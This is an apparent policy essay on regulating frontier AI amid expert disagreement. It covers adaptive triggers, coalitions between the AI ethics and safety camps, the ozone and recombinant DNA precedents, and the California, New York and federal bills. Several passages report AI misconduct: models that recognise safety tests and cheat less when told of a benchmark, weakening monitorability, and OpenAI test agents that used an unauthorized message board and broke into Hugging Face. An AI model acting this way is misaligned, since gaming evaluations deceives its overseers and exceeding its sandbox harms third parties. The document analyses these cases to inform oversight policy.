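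An adaptive rule follows that advice by starting with light duties and preparing heavier ones. It eases the Collingridge dilemma but doesn't remove it, because legislators have to write the triggers early, when they know least about what to measure. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows how quickly a measure can go out of date. The text was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it was published the next month, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had until recently considered out of reach. A legislature that had chosen that test as a trigger, expecting the danger to be distant, would have had to act almost at once or explain why a breakthrough on it no longer signaled danger.

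Agencies are slow even when they know what to change. If a regulator needs 18 months to revise a threshold and developers release a new frontier model every four months, four more models will be out before the revision takes effect. Automatic triggers help because they need no new decision, but only if they apply at the right time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. A duty that begins at release would come too late to address those early risks.

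Companies that write their own triggers can also change them. Anthropic's idea of lowering safeguards if a competitor crosses a threshold without them is understandable, since a company gains little from restraint if its rivals ignore the danger. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

False alarms add to the pressure. Suppose ten developers each test four models a year, 1 in 100 models is really dangerous, and the test catches every dangerous model but also wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. In an average year, 40 tests produce

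$$40 \times 0.01 = 0.4 \text{ true alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 40 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 2 \text{ false ones}$$

About five in six alarms are false, even though the test is quite good. After a few years of this, many people would want to raise the threshold, and they would have evidence to support them. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility, while missed ones let harm build up unseen. A law can at least require the regulator to approve any change, publish the reasons, and make no change while a model is under assessment. These requirements protect the threshold from a single company in a hurry, but not from an industry that lobbies the regulator for years.

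Harm without warning is a more serious problem for adaptive rules. The water agency could check its supplies every five years because aquifers fall slowly. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that a warning sign must leave time to respond, and that where everyone keeps information secret, it may appear only when a response is already due. If the people who fear deceptive alignment are right, there may be no warning sign at all, and then only protections already in place would help. An adaptive rule that begins gently is therefore not neutral between the two camps, because it works best if the skeptics are right that real danger would show itself first.

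### When models recognize the test

Triggers based on tests rely on models behaving in tests as they do in use, and often they don't. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did much better when they were told the test's true purpose and much worse when they were told a false one.

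An informal experiment found an error in the more dangerous direction, where a test makes a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a law set a trigger at a cheating rate of 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would meet it without the added sentence but not with it.

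The problem isn't limited to American companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, recognize tests and adjust their answers.

A regulator can't correct test results with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test. OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests, while Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved better when it was told about a test. A margin could work if models always behaved better in tests, just as one can correct for a scale that always reads 2 kilograms light.

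The alternative, watching models in real use, is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Some evidence is harder for a model to distort. Training compute, security inspections and incident records don't depend on how a model behaves when it suspects a test, although incident records exist only after something has gone wrong. A human uplift study is also harder to distort than a test of the model alone, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help, but a model that recognized the study could still hold back that help.

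A law could also make unreliable testing enough to trigger the stricter duties. The developer would have to meet them until an outside evaluator could show that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. This would guard against the case in which testing and reporting does worst, when the hazard is likely and tests catch little. But if most frontier models recognize tests, most of them would fall under the stricter duties from the start, and a legislature that had voted for testing and reporting would have adopted something close to licensing.

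## Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on priorities

One senator might want outside audits of AI models because a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, and another because a future model could help someone make a pathogen. They can vote for the same bill without agreeing on which danger is worse. If legislators often do this, that disproves premise 3 of the argument from disagreement, which is that legislatures don't adopt rules without an agreed estimate or ranking of the risks.

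Lawyers call such a deal an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described them as common in well-functioning legal systems. When people can't agree on a principle, they move to a more specific question, where they can agree on a result and a narrow reason for it. Members of a town council may disagree about whether animals have rights and still all vote to ban dogfighting, some to protect the dogs and others because of the gambling.

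*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy. Stix and Maas recommend it when a theoretical dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. The dispute about catastrophic risk seems to meet the first condition, since months of argument hardly moved the forecasters on either side. Stix and Maas admit that others could contest the urgency. One example they give is a rule against AI-generated disinformation. Some people would support it to protect the next election, and others because a society that can't agree on basic facts would handle a later AI crisis badly.

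### Two camps that rarely meet

Most researchers who worry about AI belong to one of two communities. AI ethics researchers study present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. AI safety researchers study how systems fail or escape control, and many of them worry about catastrophe.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 74 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68 percent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers.

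Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort about 3,500 papers by how they treat the other field, and checked 272 of the results themselves. About 95 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 were attempts to discredit it, and 59 were attempts to connect the two. The 95 percent figure probably overstates the divide, because someone writing about noise in image recognition has little reason to discuss hiring bias. But it suggests that the camps ignore each other much more often than they attack each other.

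Stix and Maas warn that politicians may treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. Their example is nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated subject to two sides.

### Six rules and who can support them

Both camps have reasons to support each of these six rules:

| Rule | Reason for people worried about present harms | Reason for people worried about catastrophe |
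|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn who is getting hurt | Regulators learn of near misses |
| Independent audits | Companies may hide bias or harm to users | Companies may hide dangerous capabilities |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can expose harmful products | Staff can expose failed safety tests |
| Security duties | Thieves can't get personal data | Thieves can't get dangerous models |
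| Liability | Victims get compensation | Recklessness costs companies money |
| Development pause | Companies stop expanding while existing harms go unfixed | Safety research gets time to catch up |

Agreeing on the details of incident reporting is harder, because the camps disagree about what counts as an incident. A law that covers only deaths and large losses would miss a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 10,000 women, since no single rejection is a disaster. A model that tries to copy itself out of a test may harm nobody, but safety researchers would consider it one of the most important events of the year. A law could require reports of both kinds of event.

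Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found little sign that ethics researchers have considered such a compromise. Among papers that tried to connect AI safety and AI ethics, 13 of the 38 safety papers discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 ethics papers.

The two camps disagree about what independent auditors should examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a list of risks for auditors of leading AI companies. The list covers nearly all of the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, but leaves out incidents without very significant harm and those involving specialized systems. It also isn't designed for structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions around it, for example by concentrating power. Many ethics researchers care most about the harms it leaves out. The camps agree more about how auditors should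 work, because both doubt that current tests measure what they are supposed to. Among the papers that engaged with the other field, about three-quarters from each side discussed this problem.

**Whistleblower protection** is probably the easiest of the six to agree on because it puts little burden on companies unless they have something to hide. The camps could still disagree about which disclosures to protect. If a law covers only warnings about catastrophe, a company could fire an engineer for revealing that its chatbot encourages self-harm.

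Security duties are uncontroversial when they only require companies to guard their systems, but divisive when they would stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model. Safety researchers mostly study how criminals could misuse such models, whereas ethics researchers also ask who can afford AI and who controls it. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the central disagreement is about how much centralized control is justified.

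**Liability** works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A person whom a company wrongly refused a loan can sue, but no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Even in a smaller catastrophe, a company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay at most 5 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it far less than the size of the harm warrants. People worried about catastrophe therefore also want duties that apply before any harm occurs. Companies might accept these duties if complying protected them from lawsuits, but that would take away the ability to sue, which people focused on present harms wanted most. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the people most vulnerable to AI risks aren't the ones most responsible for reducing them.

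A **development pause** is the hardest rule to agree on. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as a sign of common ground, which seems to overstate the agreement. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose work the letter cited, replied that it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people. Yet they agreed with some of its other recommendations, such as labeling synthetic media, and wanted regulation to enforce transparency.

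A pause also has to end, and people can't set the conditions for ending it without returning to their reasons for wanting it. One camp would want evidence that developers can control their models. The other might want consent for training data or better pay for data workers, and wouldn't see why passing a safety test should end the pause.

In September 2026, a real coalition agreed on a similar set of rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The others included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They mentioned whistleblower protection and safety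 rules for children's use of chatbots more briefly, and didn't mention liability or a pause.

However, the signatories agreed on more than rules. Their letter describes "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", so the consumer and family groups also signed a statement of the other camp's reason. They may believe it, or they may have accepted a sentence they wouldn't have written. Signing a letter is also much easier than agreeing on the text of a law.

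### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some people refuse to join such coalitions because they think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known version of this claim, a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Roytburg and Miller describe the worry as one about limited talent and funding as well as limited attention.

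Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, some read five about its immediate risks, some read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various effects of AI.

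The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines also distracted people, those who read them should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. These are the differences:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
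|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the Study 1 result was clearly significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction claim. The best evidence for the claim is the 0.42 fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not appear in the larger Study 3. Participants also consistently considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

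This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, because survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a committee may have time for only one AI bill in a session. The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage and funding.

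Concern about catastrophic risk may have crowded out other AI regulation in the EU, where duties for frontier models took effect before the delayed rules for hiring tools. But it is hard to say whether the technical standards for hiring tools would have been ready sooner if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

Attention to one danger can also help with another, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that it usually does. A legislature that hires experts to deal with frontier models can also ask them about chatbots for children. People worried about catastrophe may even need the help of those focused on more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that concern about AI rises when advocates talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction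 have not led to lasting public action.

### The ozone treaty

Governments sometimes act without scientific agreement, as they did when they adopted an ozone treaty in 1987. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

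The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was still in dispute. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, explains that lawmakers started with uses that people could give up at little or no cost, and left refrigerators for later. He adds that the science then became more uncertain as researchers discovered how complicated the atmosphere was. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* reports that in 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 7 percent if production of the two main CFCs continued at 1977 levels.

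In 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Models had not predicted it, and researchers didn't yet agree on its cause. Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls that the science was still "speculative" during the talks. The models gave different and often contradictory forecasts each time scientists refined them, and scientists had detected neither the expected ozone loss at middle latitudes nor any of the predicted harm. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that the evidence wasn't conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

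Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC production by half, before the strongest evidence arrived. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Antarctic expedition that identified chlorine as the main cause of the ozone hole ended that October, and ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere were first reported in March 1988.

So premise 3 is false as a general claim about governments, although several things made this agreement easier to reach than one on AI would be. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how US officials led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel fought others in the government, questioning both the science and the cost. In May 1987, President Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits around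 100 times the costs. Reagan sided with the treaty's supporters the next month.

If the 100-to-1 ratio of benefits to costs assumed that the theory was right, an official who gave the theory only a 2 percent chance should still have expected the benefits to be twice the costs. The advisers could estimate that ratio because researchers knew roughly how ultraviolet light affects skin cancer rates. But people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe, so no one can produce a ratio that both camps would trust.

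Industry also had an alternative to CFCs. DuPont patented a way to make one in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Developers of general AI have no substitute that does the same work without the risk. The first version of the treaty covered only eight chemicals, and testing a tank for CFCs is easier than identifying a dangerous model.

The negotiators did agree about some of the science. Benedick calls a shared body of data and analysis a "prerequisite" for the treaty, and says the likely consequences of losing the ozone layer were clear to everyone, even though its condition at the time was not. To allow for new evidence, the treaty set up expert panels to review the science regularly, and governments later expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

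Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but not perfect. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports unexpected new emissions of several banned chemicals. Scientists can at least detect these emissions by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal a secret AI training run.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work until they could discuss it.

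About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They didn't know whether genetically altered bacteria could survive outside the laboratory or make anyone ill. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request for a moratorium, now wanted to lift it without new restrictions, while others thought some experiments should not happen at all.

The scientists agreed to sort experiments by estimated danger and use stricter containment for the more dangerous ones, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They would postpone the riskiest experiments. This was risk-based regulation, based on very rough estimates of the danger. It helped that the organizers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, since people would have disagreed about both. Lawyers also warned the scientists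 that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound researchers the NIH funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed them as later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared. Stix and Maas count Asilomar as a success for cooperation among scientists and credit it with encouraging public debate.

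But Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, so this case fits premise 3, which is only about legislatures. It still counts against the conclusion of the argument from disagreement, because the United States regulated the research through an agency that already controlled its funding.

Few governments have that kind of power over general AI. Private companies pay for frontier models and don't depend on public grants that a government could withdraw. They have also invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, whereas the biologists of 1975 were mostly academics with little money at stake (Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was founded in 1976). Containment is also harder for AI. Biologists could weaken a bacterium and test how long it survived, but a frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test, and OpenAI's models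 have already broken into another company's systems.

### When the dispute moves into the standards

The main objection to incompletely theorized agreements is that they may only postpone the argument. Suppose both camps vote for a law requiring independent auditors to assess "serious risks." A standards committee then has to decide which risks are serious. If an audit is limited to 1,000 hours, time spent on pathogens leaves less for bias, so the committee has to set the priorities that the legislators avoided setting. The companies can afford to send someone to all of the committee's meetings, which few voters will follow.

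Stix and Maas think a vague agreement could be worse than none, because it hides the disagreement without producing any action. They contrast a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which almost anyone could accept, with a certification scheme with specified safety tests, which is a real agreement on policy.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" from agreement on particular practices. Abstract phrases can work in a constitution because courts spend decades deciding what they mean, but a regulator of frontier models can't wait that long.

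Legislators could write more of the detail into the law, as in the Montreal Protocol, which specified the chemicals, percentages and dates. An AI law could list the risks that every audit must cover, set a minimum share of the work for each, and state what happens if the standards are late. Legislators would then have to argue about some of these details themselves, and a few supporters might leave. But the camps would be arguing about how to divide 1,000 hours of audit work, which is much easier to compromise on than the probability of extinction.

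Camps with different priorities can agree on rules for audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, because a law can add one camp's demands to the other's. This doesn't work for a pause or for open-weight models, where the demands can't be combined. For example, a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't.

Even a detailed agreement can break down. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when they will stop agreeing. If an audit found that a model was slightly biased and very good at biology, the two camps could disagree about whether to allow its release. Stix and Maas therefore see these agreements as a stopgap, and worry that an early deal on one policy could end discussions that would have led both camps to a better policy.

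### Could a scientific body narrow the disagreement?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that many people produce evidence about AI and a few summarize it, but nobody has an established way to turn it into consensus. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available, but doesn't think its writers should also be responsible for building consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, do this because researchers respect it and more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He acknowledges that the AI industry funds much of the conference, but thinks NeurIPS can manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review. This may be optimistic, since a finding that frontier models are dangerous could cost its sponsors far more than a rejected paper would.

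His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organizations nominate experts, who discuss the evidence for years without voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in words with fixed meanings.

Those fixed meanings would be awkward for AI. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers any probability from 0 to 33 percent, which includes both the skeptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent from the 2023 forecasting project. An AI panel could truthfully report that all the experts consider a catastrophe unlikely while hiding a more than hundredfold difference between their estimates. The IPCC has narrower terms, such as "exceptionally unlikely" for less than 1 percent, but the camps would disagree about using them.

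The IPCC is also slow. It has published six full assessments since 1988, while new frontier models come out every few months. Agreement among climate scientists has not stopped emissions from rising. The ozone treaty, by contrast, came before scientists had settled the main question.

AI experts agree more readily about what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports strong agreement across companies and countries on research priorities. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A law might create those incentives, whereas more research would not.

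A standing body would probably be most useful on narrower questions, as the ozone panels were. It could report whether current models help novices grow viruses, how often agents ignore their instructions, or which safety tests models have learned to recognize. Both camps in the 2023 project said evidence of dangerous abilities would affect their views, and a panel with access to the companies' data could provide such evidence within months. Legislators could then impose duties based on its findings without asking it to estimate the probability of extinction.

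## What has blocked and what has passed in the United States

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models and New York's has passed one, even though experts disagreed about the risk. California's governor vetoed one bill, and the other two became law. Congress has considered at least half a dozen proposals in 2026 and passed none. Premise 3 of the argument from disagreement, that legislatures don't adopt rules without agreement about the risk, is therefore false for two of the largest states. It might still hold for Congress, depending on why the federal bills stalled.

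### Two bills in California and one in New York

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. These are the main differences:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | RAISE Act after amendment |
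|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people dead or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
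| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Dead | In force since January 2026 | Replaced | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, neither of which SB 53 requires. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The plan must also cover independent assessments, security for unreleased models and the response to incidents.

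In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if a smaller one turned out to be dangerous. He also said the bill ignored where a system would be used, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

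The objection about size can't explain why he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, $10^{26}$ operations, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither bill covers small but dangerous models.

The request for evidence explains more. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who has argued for evidence-based AI policy, helped write it. The report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 follows it closely. But it didn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. The 272 experts in the Delphi survey were giving their first answers in the month Newsom signed SB 53, and they later split sharply over that question.

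The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in how much the bill could cost developers. A developer that had spent $100 million on training compute could have been fined $10 million for a first violation under SB 1047, and can be fined $1 million under SB 53. Fines were probably the smaller part of the potential cost, since a company that couldn't release a model might lose billions in sales. Many of the largest developers had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety plans, so for them SB 53 mostly made that promise legally binding. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support but endorsed SB 53.

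The developers' 2025 test results on biological weapons may also have made Newsom more willing to sign a bill, but they don't explain why the one he signed was much weaker than the one he had vetoed. If new evidence had been the main reason he signed, we would expect the bill to be at least as strict.

In both states, the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" was dropped before a bill became law. Applying such a ban requires judging how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that. The duties to publish a plan and report incidents require no such judgment, and they became law. Majorities in both houses of both legislatures had voted for the ban without an agreed estimate of that likelihood, but the governors objected. Illinois has since followed with its own frontier safety bill, SB 315.

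### From a June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025, Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate struck the provision from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the defeat to opposition within the Republican party. The White House kept trying to replace state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

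In the first days of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). During the same days, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

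Some of the objections to the draft came from people who take the danger seriously. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The bill sorts developers by size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

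| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent $10 billion | Hire a licensed private organization to assess its safety continuously |

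The fines are much larger than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A very large developer that broke one rule for a year could owe $365 million, or about 7 percent of the minimum revenue for that tier.

The bill takes almost all of its definition of catastrophe from SB 53. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A Republican and a Democrat could agree on this definition because it specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely.

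The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require private organizations to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. To use invented figures, suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent expects a loss of $10 billion and approves, while one who puts it at 10 percent expects a loss of $1 trillion and objects. The developer chooses which organization to hire, so it has a reason to prefer one that considers catastrophe unlikely.

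The sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem. An assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the assessors remain independent. These are sensible protections against corruption, but an assessor who sincerely believes the risk is low could satisfy all of them.

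King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, sees the same arrangement as a strength, because licensed assessors can keep up with the technology better than technical standards written into a statute. The compute threshold is less flexible, because the official in charge could raise it but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

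In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

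The FRONTIER Act would probably have treated the break-in as a reportable incident. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. OpenAI would have had to notify the Commerce Department by that deadline, and enforcing the requirement would not have required an estimate of catastrophic risk.

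Stopping the model would have been harder. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, but only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The break-in killed nobody, so the Secretary would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen. If the developer objected, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof.

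Politicians soon used the incident in their arguments. When three members of the House proposed another bill in November, one of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". California sued OpenAI over the break-in that month, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the June draft was written before the break-in, so the incident didn't start the federal effort, and Congress hasn't yet passed a bill in response to it. Four or five months is a short time to judge by, since the ozone treaty took more than two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

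### The September talks

In September, the heads of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, began calling for a slower race (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that development must slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further, with a ban on superintelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years.

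The proposal with the best chance of passing came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. The next day, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

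The three senators never published their draft, so its contents are known only from people close to the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also have overridden state laws. The negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

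The Senate negotiators restored the power to block a release, which California and New York had dropped. They did this while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, which suggests that a strict rule was conceivable even without agreement among experts.

Klobuchar and Cruz couldn't agree on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to what he called the patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wasn't part of the negotiations. She opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports.

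The companies also disagreed. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, along with Democrats and safety groups, feared the bill would let the industry police itself.

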